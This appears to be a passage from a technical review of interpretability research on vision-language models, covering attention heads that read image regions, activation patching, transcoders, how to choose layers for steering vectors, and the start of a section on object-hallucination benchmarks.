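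The gaze heads are nearly sufficient for reading the letter, but not necessary. When only they and the shape token could attend to the image, the model still answered correctly in 95.1% of cases, against 4.8% with random heads in their place. With the gaze heads blocked from the image, 88.2% of answers stayed correct, because the tokens between the shape token and the colon had also picked up information about the letter. When Gandikota and colleagues blocked both routes, only 2.6% stayed correct. Salazar and colleagues found a similar alternative route in a smaller Qwen3-VL model, which could still recognise objects after they blocked the last position from attending to the image.

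The gaze heads seem to retrieve a concept that the model has not yet put into a particular language. The researchers showed the model coloured shapes without letters and asked about them in English, German, French or Chinese. They then replaced the gaze heads' outputs with those from a run that used a different picture and a question in a different language. In 82.0% of cases, the model named the shape from the other picture, always in the language of the original question. A different set of 16 heads in layers 19 to 35, the language heads, could change "circle" to "cercle" without changing the shape. The MLPs in the last layers use the outputs of both sets of heads to write the word.

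| Heads | Position | Layers | Activation patched | Expected change | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 binding heads | shape token | 15–21 | outputs | 85.9% | at most 0.1% |
| 16 relay heads | colon | mostly 19–23 | values | 87.5% | at most 0.1% |
| 32 gaze heads | colon | 19–34 | queries | 74.0% | 0.0% |
| 16 language heads | last position and each new token | 19–35 | outputs | 95.3% | 0.0% |

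Four of the binding heads and four of the relay heads are also among the 32 gaze heads, so a head can have different roles at different positions. The same binding and relay heads also worked, without a new search, when the question named a colour ("the red circle") or an object ("the cat"). The gaze heads are more specialised. When each panel held a three-letter word and the model had to write it, giving the gaze heads the source's image values produced the source's word in only 1.4% of cases and its first letter in another 15.8%, so other heads must read the rest.

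### Listing several regions without repeating one

If four of six panels contain a heart, the model has to list four letters and keep track of which panels it has covered. Gandikota and colleagues tested three ways it might do this. After writing the letters from panels 2 and 4 in a source run, the model could store a count (two letters written), a set (panels 2 and 4 done) or a position (done up to panel 4). The researchers copied the residual stream from the source run's last comma into a target run that had written nothing and had hearts in panels 1, 2, 3 and 6. The target run should continue with panel 3 if the model stores a count, panel 1 if it stores a set, and panel 6 if it stores a position.

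At layers 13 to 18, the model in the target run usually answered as if it had received a count. At layer 20 it answered from panel 6 in 98.4% of cases, so by that layer the comma held a position, which the paper calls a cursor. At the last letter written, the binding heads help set the cursor by matching that letter to its panel. When the researchers made the letter appear one panel further right, the model skipped a panel in 84.2% of cases.

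The experiment suggests one reason long descriptions repeat objects. On ordinary photographs, when the researchers blocked the comma from attending to the object the model had just named, the model named that object again in 79.6% of cases.

### Redirecting gaze heads in comic strips

Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, had earlier found heads of this kind by their attention alone. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B comic strips of six panels and asked about each panel in turn. The gaze score of a head is

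score = (1/6) Σ A_kk

where A_kk is the attention that the last position gives to panel k when the question is about panel k, averaged over 500 strips. A head scores well only if its attention moves to the right panel as the question changes. The 100 highest-scoring heads, about 9% of the total, lay mostly in layers 20 to 28.

They then asked the model what was happening in the strip while forcing those 100 heads to attend to one chosen panel. On 500 new strips, with each panel as the target in turn, the answer described the chosen panel 83.1% of the time, as judged by Claude Sonnet. Chance was 16.7%, and the same intervention on random heads from layers 20 to 35 gave 14.6%. When the target switched every 50 tokens, the model's narration moved from panel to panel in roughly the chosen order. On photographs of everyday scenes from the COCO dataset, redirecting the heads to an object made the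 model name it 76.5% of the time, compared with 25.9% for random heads.

The 83.1% is a best-case result. Some other wordings of the question lowered it to between 64.7% and roughly the high seventies, and using 150 heads instead of 100 lowered it to 75.6%. Random heads did better, reaching 38.6%, when the researchers drew them from the entire lower half of the gaze ranking, so redirection does not depend wholly on the gaze heads.

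Applying the intervention to all 1,152 heads produced nonsense and a score of 0.9%. This is expected, because the intervention adds a huge number to the attention scores of the chosen panel. After the softmax, that panel gets practically all the attention, including what would have gone to text. With every head affected, the model can no longer attend to the question or its own previous words.

Gandikota and Bau repeated the search in other models, using the number of heads that worked best in each:

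| Model | Gaze heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 2 to 32 billion parameters | 69–83% | 1–15% |
| Ovis1.5-8B | 68.7% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 66.2% | 0.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 62.7% | 31.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 39.0% | 13.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 35.3% | 26.7% |
| Bunny-3B | 8.3% | 0.0% |

They conclude that the LLaVA models and Bunny have no comparable set, although LLaVA-1.5's 39.0% suggests a weak version of one. They hypothesize that this is because the vision encoder was frozen during training in these three models, but trained together with the language model in the others. Image resolution could also explain the result for LLaVA-1.5, which normally pads a picture to a square and shrinks it to 336 pixels a side. Each panel in a strip of six square panels would then get only 4 × 4 patches.

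### How such heads arise in training

We can't tell from a trained model whether a frozen encoder prevents these heads from forming. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small models from random weights and followed how they learned to connect words to a scene. Their main data came from transcripts of conversations with children, which include notes on what is happening. Each noun had one token for the notes and another for speech, so the models had no built-in clue that the "book" in the scene and the spoken "book" were related.

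They measured grounding by comparing two contexts that differ only in the scene:

gain = average of [log P(spoken word, matching scene) − log P(spoken word, other scene)]

If the model gives the spoken "book" a probability of 0.20 when the scene contains a book and 0.05 when it contains a toy, the gain is log 4, or about 1.4. A positive gain appeared during training, and simple co-occurrence statistics could not fully explain it. The connection between the scene and the spoken word was strongest in the middle layers. In one example, a single head in layer 7 moved information from the "horse" in the scene to the position where the model predicts the spoken "horse".

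Transformers and Mamba-2, which can both retrieve earlier content, learned the connection, but LSTMs, an older type of network that compresses everything into one running state, did not. The connection also appeared when the scene was a real photograph. The encoder in that experiment was frozen, so freezing the encoder doesn't by itself stop a model from learning to ground words, at least when the language model is trained from scratch. The same may not hold for a backbone already trained on language, as in LLaVA.

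### Choosing heads by attention or by effect

Gaze scoring takes less computation than patching. It took 3,000 ordinary runs, using six questions on each of 500 strips. Patching 1,152 heads separately on 200 pairs, in both directions, takes 460,800 runs, although these can reuse the processing of the image.

Causal search takes more work but seems to find better heads. On the letter task, Gandikota and colleagues compared their 32 gaze heads with the 100 found using comic strips. Patching the queries moved the answer to the source's panel in 74.0% of cases with the 32 heads and 64.2% with the 100. When the heads read the source's image values, the figures were 93.7% and 50.0%. Of the 32 heads, 23 were also among the 100. But the smaller set had an advantage, because the researchers had selected it on the letter task itself, while the larger set came from describing comics. A causal search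 on comic strips would show how much of the gap comes from the method.

The attention pattern used to select heads also matters. Gandikota and Bau applied the same intervention to heads chosen by two older criteria. One selects "image heads", which attend unusually strongly to the image as a whole, and the other selects "localization heads", whose attention to the image is concentrated in a small area.

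| Number of heads redirected | Gaze score | Image heads | Localization heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45.3% | 10.0% | 24.3% |
| 100 | 83.1% | 69.0% | 60.2% |

Only 13 heads appeared in all three sets of 100. The gaze score probably works better because it compares attention across questions, and a head can attend strongly to the image for reasons unrelated to the question. But none of these criteria could reliably find the relay heads, because those heads work by attending to text.

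### When the cheap approximation fails

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda described in 2022, estimates the effects of all components at once. It uses the gradient, the rate at which the answer's score would change if a component's activation changed slightly. For a component with activation a in one run and a′ in the other, the estimate is

effect ≈ (a′ − a) × ∂LD/∂a

where LD is the score of the correct answer minus that of the alternative. Two forward passes and one backward pass provide everything the formula needs, so researchers can score hundreds of thousands of components.

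The estimate assumes that the model's output changes linearly between the two runs. It fails when the true relationship is curved and the swap is large, as can happen with attention. Suppose a head gives the right panel a weight of w = 1 / (1 + e^−x), where x is that panel's lead in attention score over everything else. If a swap takes x from 8 to −8, w falls from 0.9997 to 0.0003, a drop of almost 1. But the slope at x = 8 is only 0.0003, so multiplying it by the change of −16 gives an estimated drop of 0.005, about two hundred times too small. The method can therefore miss heads with very sharp attention, which is what one would expect of heads that read one panel and ignore the rest.

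Averaging the gradient over several points between the two inputs improves the estimate. In the example, five evenly spaced points give 0.95, close to the true fall of 0.999. But the model is then processing mixtures of real inputs, which it wasn't trained on, and averaging doesn't solve the problem of backup heads. Attribution patching is therefore best used to draw up a shortlist of heads to confirm with exact patching.

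### Separate circuits for pictures and text

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, used the averaged version to study why models do better when the same information comes as text. They wrote five tasks, each in an image form and a text form. In the counting task, for example, the model saw either a picture of objects or a list of their names. For each form, they built a circuit from the highest-scoring heads and MLP units in Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. They checked each circuit by replacing everything outside it with activations from another prompt, and required the circuit to keep at least 80% of the full model's preference for the right answer. A circuit that passes is sufficient, but it may still be missing components that the approximation scored too low.

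The picture and text circuits overlapped by 12% at the question's tokens and 38% at the last position (0% is the overlap of random sets, and 100% is identity). They had almost nothing in common at the positions of the picture or list. Yet the circuits worked nearly as well as before when the researchers swapped the parts that process the question, or the parts that produce the answer, so different components can evidently do the same job at those stages. Swapping the parts that process the picture and the list reduced performance to that of randomly chosen components.

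The vectors of the image tokens become more similar to those of the matching text through the layers. Nikankin and colleagues suspected that this happens too late, after the question's tokens have already read the image. They ran each picture through the model, saved the image tokens' vectors from the upper half of the network, and inserted them into the lower half in a second run. Making this information available earlier, a method called back-patching, raised accuracy on pictures by 4.6 percentage points on average and closed about 32% of the accuracy gap between pictures and text.

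Individual gains varied widely around the average. Pixtral gained 17.8 points on judging the mood of a scene, which accounts for about a quarter of the total gain, while Qwen2-VL gained 0.3 points on recalling facts about a pictured person or landmark. The researchers also tried many combinations of layers and reported the best for each case. Because the second run gives the image tokens extra processing, they back-patched the text prompts as a control, which produced smaller gains in about 79% of cases. This supports their explanation, but the models were already more accurate on text and had less room to improve.

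### Heads that name an object and heads that locate it

Naming an object and drawing a box around it use partly different heads. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) studied both tasks in two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and in InternVL-3.5-8B. They paired COCO photographs with copies that had the object painted out, and kept only the pairs where all three models recognised the object in the original but not in the copy.

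They first blocked later tokens from attending to the object, in groups of four layers. Performance fell most when the block was in the early-to-middle layers of LLaVA and the middle-to-late layers of InternVL. They then patched single heads from the original photograph into the copy, on 50 images. They gave each head a restoration score based on the perplexity of the correct answer, which is low when the model assigns that answer a high probability. The heads with high scores were in layers 11 to 16 in LLaVA and 16 to 22 in InternVL. Most other heads scored near zero. Some scores were negative, meaning that the patch made the correct answer less likely.

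| Model | Shared among the top 10 heads for each task | Shared among the top 50 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 2 | 20 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2 | 15 |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 1 | 18 |

Setting the most important naming heads to zero also made the models much worse at drawing boxes. Schaumlöffel and colleagues conclude that a model first identifies an object and then works out its extent. Part of the drop in box drawing may have a simpler cause, because the table shows that 20 of the top 50 naming heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B are also among its top 50 localisation heads. The comparison group was heads with values near zero, which lie mostly outside the important layers, so random heads from the important layers would be a stricter test.

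The study also examined the information available to the localisation heads. When the researchers copied an object's tokens into the surrounding patches, the predicted box grew to include them, as if the model were enclosing every patch that looked like part of the object. They argue that the arrangement of the parts hardly matters. Shuffling the tokens inside the object supports this for LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose localisation score stayed at 35.3%. In InternVL, the same shuffle cut the score from 72.6% to 37.7%, so the newer model does rely on the arrangement.

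### What transcoders add

A search over heads does not show what happens inside the MLPs, but a transcoder can. It is a wider network that researchers train to imitate one MLP, with only a few of its many units, called features, active at a time:

z = the k largest values of ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec ≈ MLP(x)

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs its input vector, showing which features are present at one point in the model. A transcoder maps the MLP's input to its output, so researchers can use it to see which features the MLP responds to and what it outputs as a result. If the features are narrow enough, people can label them with concepts such as "sea otter" or "a hand with six fingers".

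Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, trained one transcoder for each of the 34 layers of Gemma-3-4B, with 48 features active at a time. They used these to draw an attribution graph for a single prompt, in which each link from feature s to feature t has the strength

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

Here a_s is how active s is, and w is how strongly s feeds into t through the layers between them. The method fixes every attention pattern at its value for that prompt so that the links add up exactly. Whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce goes into an error node, which has no interpretation. The researchers report that features that respond to both how something looks and what it means appear only in the higher layers.

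Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph can show that information went from a patch to a word but not why a head attended to that patch. It therefore does not capture the matching that the binding heads perform in their queries and keys, so the two methods complement each other. People also have to group the features into a circuit by hand. Yang and colleagues tested their interventions on a version of the model with transcoders in place of its MLPs, which only approximates the original.

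Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, compared transcoders with sparse autoencoders on the same Gemma model. They used each to find the ten image patches that mattered most for a word in a caption, then removed those patches. In their examples, the word's probability fell more when they removed the patches found with transcoders.

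As a control, they paired photographs with questions such as "What is 20 + 30?" Removing the top patches changed nothing. They take this as evidence that transcoders respond only to real visual links, but removing any patches would have had little effect, since the answer doesn't depend on the photograph. The graphs are better evidence because they show hardly any connection between the image and the answer.

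They also tested whether they could detect hallucinations from the shape of a graph, using 100 hallucinated and 50 correct answers that GPT-5 had labelled. A simple classifier using five measurements, such as how far apart the connected tokens were, reached an AUROC of 0.68, while random guessing scored 0.55 in the same test. This is a weak signal from a small sample. Mann and colleagues got a much stronger one from ordinary probes, though on simpler yes/no questions.

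## Choosing the layer at which to steer

Even after identifying the heads that read the banana's colour, experimenters must choose where to intervene. Redirecting gaze heads requires searching for them first. The more common method, adding a steering vector to the residual stream, requires choosing a layer, positions and strength. In published results, the best layer ranges from a quarter of the way up the backbone to close to the top. This range is partly due to differences between models and concepts, and partly to where and how strongly experimenters added the vector.

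### Building a steering vector

Suppose we want the model to call the blue banana green. The usual method takes the difference between two averages:

1. Choose a layer, then run the model on photographs of green objects and on copies of the same photographs in other colours.
2. Save the residual stream at that layer for each run, either averaged over the image tokens or at the last position alone.
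3. Subtract the average for the other colours from the average for green, and divide the result by its length. This gives a direction v of length 1.
4. Run the model on the blue banana and add a multiple of v at chosen positions in that layer.
5. Repeat step 4 with a random direction of the same length.
6. Check that the output is still fluent and that answers to unrelated questions have not changed.

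A probe's weights could supply the direction instead, but they are trained to tell the two groups apart and may rely on a feature that later layers ignore. Adding the difference of means moves a vector from where one group typically lies towards where the other does. That difference also includes anything else that varies between the groups, so if the green photographs contain more leaves, it will partly represent leaves. Using recoloured copies of the same photographs reduces this problem.

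Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide a good example of the random-direction control in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* They showed Qwen3-VL-8B photographs of faces, asked how the person felt, and began the reply with "They feel". Adding the vector for an emotion at the image tokens raised the log-probability of that emotion's word by 5.34 on average, which multiplies its probability by about 200. The log-probability of the words for the other five emotions fell by 1.55. Random vectors of the same length raised the log-probabilities of both the target emotion's word and the other words by less than 0.3, so the effect depended on the direction. The effect was also fairly specific, since steering changed the emotion the model named for 47% of the faces but its answer about the person's gender for only 2%.

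A large average shift does not always change the model's answer. In another test on 3,500 faces, the disgust vector made the model answer "disgusted" for only 32 (under 1%), while the other five vectors produced their target answers for 14 to 60%.

Fluency needs a separate check because broken text can score well on some measures of success. In *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026) measured how close the output was in meaning to the target concept and how often the model named the concept. At five times the normal steering strength, the output was closer in meaning to the concept than at any weaker setting. But in the last layers the model named the concept much less often, probably because steering this strong left it unable to write proper sentences.

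### Scaling the strength

The norm, or length, of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Because every layer adds to the residual stream, the stream's norm usually grows with depth. Suppose it is 50 at layer 5 and 250 at layer 25. A steering vector with norm 10 then has 20% of the stream's norm at layer 5 but only 4% at layer 25. If the vector works at layer 5 and fails at layer 25, this may simply be because it was five times weaker relative to the stream.

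Wang and colleagues avoid this by making the added vector a fixed share of each token's own norm:

h ← h + α‖h‖v

Their main experiments use α = 0.12, or 12%. Xing and colleagues use a share of the layer's average norm ρ, which they estimate from 40 images:

h ← h + s ρ v

Their usual value of s is 0.5. The two rules differ when a few tokens have unusually large norms, as some background image tokens do. The first rule gives those tokens a very large push. Under the second, they raise the average norm, which increases the push on all the other tokens.

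Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026), in *Through the LENS*, take another approach and move each vector part of the way towards a target μ in the same layer:

h ← (1 − α)h + αμ

A statistical model fitted to a layer's activations divides them into 8,192 neighbourhoods, and the centre of one neighbourhood serves as the target, μ. The size of the push then adjusts to the layer automatically.

A comparison between layers may not be fair even if the push at each layer is the same share of the norm. Suppose photographs of green objects naturally differ from photographs of other objects by 2% of the norm at layer 5 and by 10% at layer 25. A push of 12% is then six times the natural difference at layer 5 but only 1.2 times at layer 25. Deng and colleagues solve this problem by using the natural difference itself as the strength, but the push can then be a different share of the norm at each layer.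 Neither unit is obviously right, and Xing and colleagues caution that their ranking of layers holds only for their scaling rule.

### Why image tokens lose influence with depth

Steering at image tokens works less well in later layers, even though the image can still be read there. Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, studied this in LLaVA-Next 7B. They computed a difference of means for each of 50 random pairs of classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then showed the model a picture of one class and added the vector pointing from that class towards the other at every image token. When they steered a photograph of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", the model described a picnic, which changed the object but kept the outdoor setting.

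GPT-4o-mini rated each answer for coherence and for how far it had moved towards the new class. At deeper layers, the same amount of steering had less effect. Rajaram and colleagues suspected that the model no longer used the image tokens there, so they set them all to zero, at one layer at a time. In early layers this ruined the model's descriptions, but after layer 12 it barely affected their coherence. The likely reason is that by then the text positions already hold the image information needed for the answer, so no later head carries the edit to it.

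The zeroing experiment is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because a model can write a fluent description of a picture it has not seen. Coherence therefore does not show whether the model still needs the image. As in other ablations with zeros, disruption may also explain part of the early damage. Rating accuracy would be a better test. Zhang and colleagues came closer to this when they deleted the image tokens from the later layers and accuracy held. But Neo and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B still reads the object's patches in layers 15 to 24, so the reading probably declines gradually after layer 12. The steering results are also limited because Rajaram and colleagues compared the same magnitude at every layer, so the growing norm may account for part of the decline.

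Xing and colleagues scaled the strength by layer and still found a decline. The table shows their results on one set of faces, as the change in log-probability for the target emotion minus the average change for the others:

| Relative depth | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B | Ministral-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.25 | 9.58 | 1.93 | 2.30 |
| about 0.40 | 9.45 | 2.12 | 2.78 |
| 0.50 | 9.23 | 2.77 | 2.34 |
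| about 0.67 | 6.89 | 2.28 | 1.46 |
| about 0.86 | 1.30 | 0.37 | 0.85 |

In Qwen3-VL, the effect stayed strong from a quarter to halfway up the model and was still substantial at layer 24 of 36. Recognition also still depended on the image tokens at that layer. When Xing and colleagues removed the part of each image token's vector along the emotion directions, recognition accuracy fell from 99.3% to 81.4%, whereas removing the same number of random directions left it at 98.8%. This fits Gandikota and colleagues' finding that gaze heads in layers 19 to 34 of this model read content from image tokens. Applying the layer-12 limit from LLaVA to Qwen3-VL would rule out several layers that work well.

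Kachko and colleagues tested three layers in each of two models and also found steering less reliable in late layers (layer 29 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and layer 27 of 36 in Qwen3-VL-8B). They do not limit this remark to image tokens. For image tokens, the likely reason is again that most of the image information has already passed to the text positions. Text tokens need a different explanation, perhaps that few layers remain to turn the edit into a sentence.

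Their method worked well on image tokens in early layers. They scored outputs from 0 to 2 for fluency and presence of the concept combined. Moving the image tokens towards a mostly visual neighbourhood gave a median score of 1.31 at layer 8 of LLaVA and 1.33 at layer 9 of Qwen3-VL. These scores are optimistic, because the researchers picked the best strength for each concept using the same outputs that they scored. The input image was also plain grey, so the edit did not have to override any real content.

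### Steering at text positions

Xing and colleagues also kept the vector, layer and strength the same and varied only where in the sequence they added the vector. The results are changes in log-probability for Qwen3-VL at layer 24, on the same faces as before:

| Positions steered | Target emotion | Other five, on average |
|---|---|---|
| image tokens | +5.34 | −1.55 |
| question tokens | +2.50 | +0.70 |
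| start of the reply ("They feel") | +4.71 | −2.31 |
| all positions | +5.23 | −5.51 |

Adding the vector at the question tokens raised the other emotions as well, so part of its effect was to make the model more likely to name any emotion. Adding the vector at the start of the reply worked almost as well as adding it at the image tokens, although the researchers had computed it from image tokens.

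A steering vector added at the last position, which is the end of "They feel" in this experiment, can reach the output without a later attention head moving its information to another position. We therefore expect steering there to keep working in layers where steering the image tokens no longer does. Xing and colleagues compared positions at only one layer, so repeating the comparison at 0.86 of the model's depth would test this.

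An effect near the output is harder to interpret. In the last few layers, a vector for "green" at the last position may do little more than raise the score of the word "green", whatever the image shows. If we want the model to treat a banana in the image as green, and to answer accordingly when asked whether it is ripe, an earlier edit to the image tokens is more promising. A later edit at the text positions may be enough if we only want a particular tone or word.

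The vector doesn't have to come from images either. Xing and colleagues averaged the activations for stories about each emotion and added the resulting vectors at the image tokens. The story vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.24 with those from faces (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated), yet they raised the target emotion by 6.07, slightly more than the face vectors did. Rajaram and colleagues tried vectors taken from the output matrix and from the class names as text, but neither did better than a random direction. The two studies differ in model, layer and concept, but the way they built the vectors may matter most, because an average over 1,200 stories probably captures an emotion better than a single class name captures a kind of object.

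### The best layer to read and the best layer to steer

Many researchers choose the layer where a probe is most accurate. Wang and colleagues tested this rule in Qwen2.5-Omni, Phi-4-Multimodal and MiniCPM-o. They trained probes to recognise five emotions, using vectors averaged over all tokens. For steering, they gave the models neutral text prompts and added an emotion vector at the end of the prompt and at each generated token. A separate classifier then estimated the probability that the output expressed the emotion. Relative depth here is the layer number divided by that of the last layer:

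| Model | Best layer for the probe | Best layer for steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 27 (1.00) | 20 (0.74) |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) |
| MiniCPM-o | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) |

The best layers for the probe range from 0.29 to 1.00 of the network's depth, while the best layers for steering fall between 0.48 and 0.74. Wang and colleagues conclude that probing accuracy is the wrong way to choose a layer for steering, and they recommend steering between about 0.5 and 0.75 of the depth in any model.

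The abstract puts the causal gap between the two kinds of layer at about 26-fold. The figure comes from an experiment on joy in Qwen2.5-Omni with 30 prompts:

| Layers steered | Change in probability of joy | 95% interval | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 together | +0.549 | +0.393 to +0.693 | −0.098 |
| 18 alone | +0.152 | −0.004 to +0.313 | −0.067 |
| 27 alone | +0.021 | −0.078 to +0.128 | +0.019 |

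The 26-fold gap is the first result divided by the last, so it compares four injections with one. Each injection adds 12% of the norm, and because the residual stream keeps what earlier layers add, four injections can add up to several times as much as one. Wang and colleagues argue that position matters more than the number of layers, because injecting at layer 18 alone has seven times the effect of injecting at layer 27. But moving the injection from layer 27 to layer 18 raises the probability of joy by only 0.131, while injecting at all four layers instead of layer 18 alone raises it by 0.397. The interval for layer 18 also includes zero.

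The ratio is also unstable because the effect at layer 27 is so close to zero. Subtracting the random-direction result from each figure leaves an effect of 0.002 at layer 27 and 0.647 for the four layers together, which changes the ratio to more than 300.

The paper's full sweep gives a fairer comparison. It steers one layer at a time through all 28 layers, with 20 prompts and five random seeds. The best layer for joy was again layer 18, with an increase of 0.194. For anger it was layer 17 (0.079), and for sadness layer 20 (0.040). Effects were near zero in layers 0 to 5 and 25 to 27. The sweep therefore supports the claim that layer 27 is a poor place to steer this model, but the best layer's advantage is about 0.19 for joy and much smaller for the other two emotions. Even these figures are probably a little high, because each is the best of 28 layers measured on the same prompts.

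The mismatch between reading and steering is also less sharp than the table of best layers suggests. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the probe reached 95% of its peak accuracy by layer 20, the best layer for steering, and improved only slightly from there to its peak at layer 27. Across all layers, probe accuracy and steering effect were positively correlated in the three models (0.45, 0.55 and 0.36). Wang and colleagues had decided in advance to accept either of two signs of a mismatch: a correlation below 0.30, or peaks at least five layers apart. All three models met only the second criterion. Probe accuracy is therefore of some use in choosing where to steer, but the layer where it peaks is a bad choice when the accuracy curve is nearly flat.

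The evidence for a band shared by all models is even weaker. It rests on three peaks, and three layers picked at random would fall within a band that narrow about one time in six. The peak for MiniCPM-o is also doubtful. When Wang and colleagues steered that model at layers 14, 18, 22 and 27 together, joy rose by only 0.022, with an interval that included zero, whereas steering four layers in Phi-4 raised joy by 0.415. If steering hardly works in MiniCPM-o, its apparent best layer may mostly reflect noise.

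Wang and colleagues use the logit lens to explain why steering at layer 27 fails. The emotion's word ranks far down the vocabulary until layer 22 and jumps to the top at layer 23, so they argue that steering has to come before the model settles on a word. The failure may have a simpler explanation, which is that only the final normalisation and the output matrix come after layer 27. A vector added there shifts the word scores in much the same way at every step, and there are no later layers in which it could influence the planning of a joyful sentence.

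They also propose a formula in which steering works best where the probe is already accurate and enough layers remain:

effect(ℓ) ∝ max(0, accuracy(ℓ) − θ) × max(0, layers remaining − τ)

The formula predicted the best layer exactly in Qwen2.5-Omni, missed by one layer in Phi-4, and missed by nine in MiniCPM-o, with θ and τ fitted separately to each model. Fitting two parameters per model makes it easy to match a single peak, so the results in Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4 are weak evidence for the formula.

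Xing and colleagues' best layers, at about 0.25 to 0.50, mostly lie below the band that Wang and colleagues recommend. Both results can be right, because the experiments steered different positions to change different behaviours. An edit to the image tokens has to come before the text positions have finished taking information from them if it is to change how the model interprets a face, whereas an edit to the text positions can come later and still change the tone of the model's writing. The studies have no model in common, so confirming this explanation would require a layer sweep of both kinds of position in the same model.

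### Different concepts, different layers

Within one model, the best layer can also depend on the concept. Deng and colleagues steered six models towards four kinds of concept: entities such as "cat", visual styles such as "cartoon", emotions, and abstract concepts such as "justice". They computed each steering vector from the last token, using 100 pairs of pictures with and without the concept. For each test sample in two Gemma 3 models, they then found the layer where steering brought the output closest in meaning to the concept.

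| Kind of concept | Success rate at the best layer, average of six models | Spread across layers | Best layers in Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| entity | 58.7% | 0.071 | two peaks, in the middle and near the end |
| visual style | 25.7% | 0.338 | spread throughout |
| emotion | 75.4% | 0.341 | middle |
| abstract concept | 25.3% | 0.429 | late |

The success rate is how often the model named the concept. The spread is near 0 if only a few layers work and near 1 if all layers work equally well. Choosing the wrong layer therefore lowers the success rate most for entities. Steering towards emotions worked best in the middle layers, which broadly agrees with the results of Xing and colleagues and Wang and colleagues.

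Deng and colleagues conclude that models assemble abstract concepts late and represent them across many layers. But they add each vector at its natural length, so if the vector for "justice" is short until the last few layers, it will appear to work only there. Late vectors may also raise the score of the word "justice" directly, without changing how the model processes the picture. And because steering toward abstract concepts rarely succeeds at any layer, their even spread could partly reflect a weak effect everywhere. Repeating the sweep with each vector scaled to the same share of the norm would help to separate these possibilities.

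The patterns were similar in the 4-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, but differed considerably between model families. The differences between families make a universal band of layers less likely, at least for concepts other than emotions. A layer that works in a small model may be a good starting point for a larger one from the same family.

For some behaviours, there may be no good layer at which to add a steering vector. Deng and colleagues built a vector from geometry problems drawn with and without auxiliary lines, which are extra lines that help to solve a problem. Adding it raised the scores of words for relationships, such as "parallel", but not of words for actions, such as "connect". Accuracy on the problems hardly changed, rising by 1.6% in the most accurate model. A researcher who measured only the relationship words would have picked a best layer for a vector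 that barely helps with the task.

### A procedure for selecting the layer

Given these results, a layer copied from another paper is only a guess, and so is the peak of a probe. The safer course is to search for the layer in the model at hand:

1. Define success by what the model outputs, such as the share of answers that change from "blue" to "green". Log-probabilities are useful as a second measure because they register smaller effects.
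2. Divide the examples into three sets: one to build the vectors, one to choose the layer and strength, and one for the final test.
3. Choose the positions according to the aim. To change how the model interprets the image, start with the image tokens. To change tone or wording, start with the last position and the generated tokens. If both are plausible, sweep them separately.
4. At each layer, build a new vector and try several strengths, such as 5, 10 and 20% of that layer's average norm. Record the natural difference between the two groups as well.
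5. For each layer, keep the strongest effect that still passes the fluency check and leaves unrelated answers alone. Comparing layers at one fixed strength would favour those that happen to suit that strength.
6. Run several random directions at the same positions and strength, and report their effects beside those of the real vector.
7. Test the chosen layer and strength once on the third set, and give an interval for the result.

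If the method steers several layers at once, the control should match the total steering strength. For comparison with one layer steered at 12%, four layers at 3% each are fairer than four at 12% each. In DeepStack-style models such as Qwen3-VL, edits to image tokens in the first few layers need extra care because the model adds new image features to those tokens after the edit.

The search can take a lot of compute. Testing one vector at 36 layers and three strengths on 100 prompts requires 10,800 outputs, before any controls. Starting with every fourth layer reduces the first pass to 2,700, and a finer sweep can then cover the layers around the best result. A probe can help decide where to start, as long as layers with lower probe accuracy stay in the search.

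A prompt may also be enough, so it is worth testing one. When people rated 80 outputs for Kachko and colleagues, the neighbourhood method had a median score of 1.64 out of 2, compared with 1.43 for writing the concept into the prompt. On LLaVA-1.5, the prompt did slightly better.

Other researchers can use a steering result only if they know how the experimenter added the vector, and the layer number is a small part of that. A complete description would be "layer 14 of 36, counting from zero, image tokens only, 10% of the layer's average norm, vector from 100 pairs of photographs", together with the results for all the other layers.

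## Steering a model towards the image to reduce hallucination

A model describing a photograph of a blue banana on a table may add a bowl of apples that isn't there. Researchers call it object hallucination when a model mentions or confirms an object that the image does not contain. Many of them blame the language prior, since text about bananas often mentions other fruit, and they try to steer the model towards the image. Whether such a method seems to work depends partly on the test used to evaluate it.

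### Questions and captions

Half of POPE's yes/no questions, such as "Is there an apple in the image?", are about objects that are present. For the other half, POPE picks absent objects at random, from the most common objects, or from those that most often appear alongside the objects in the picture. The last version, called adversarial, is the hardest, because an apple is a reasonable guess when the picture shows a banana.

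CHAIR tests free captioning. The model describes a photograph in detail, and a program checks the objects it names against annotations. This gives two rates:

CHAIR_S = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions
CHAIR_I = hallucinated objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

Suppose one caption names four real objects, and another names five real objects and an invented one. CHAIR_S is then 50% and CHAIR_I is 10%.

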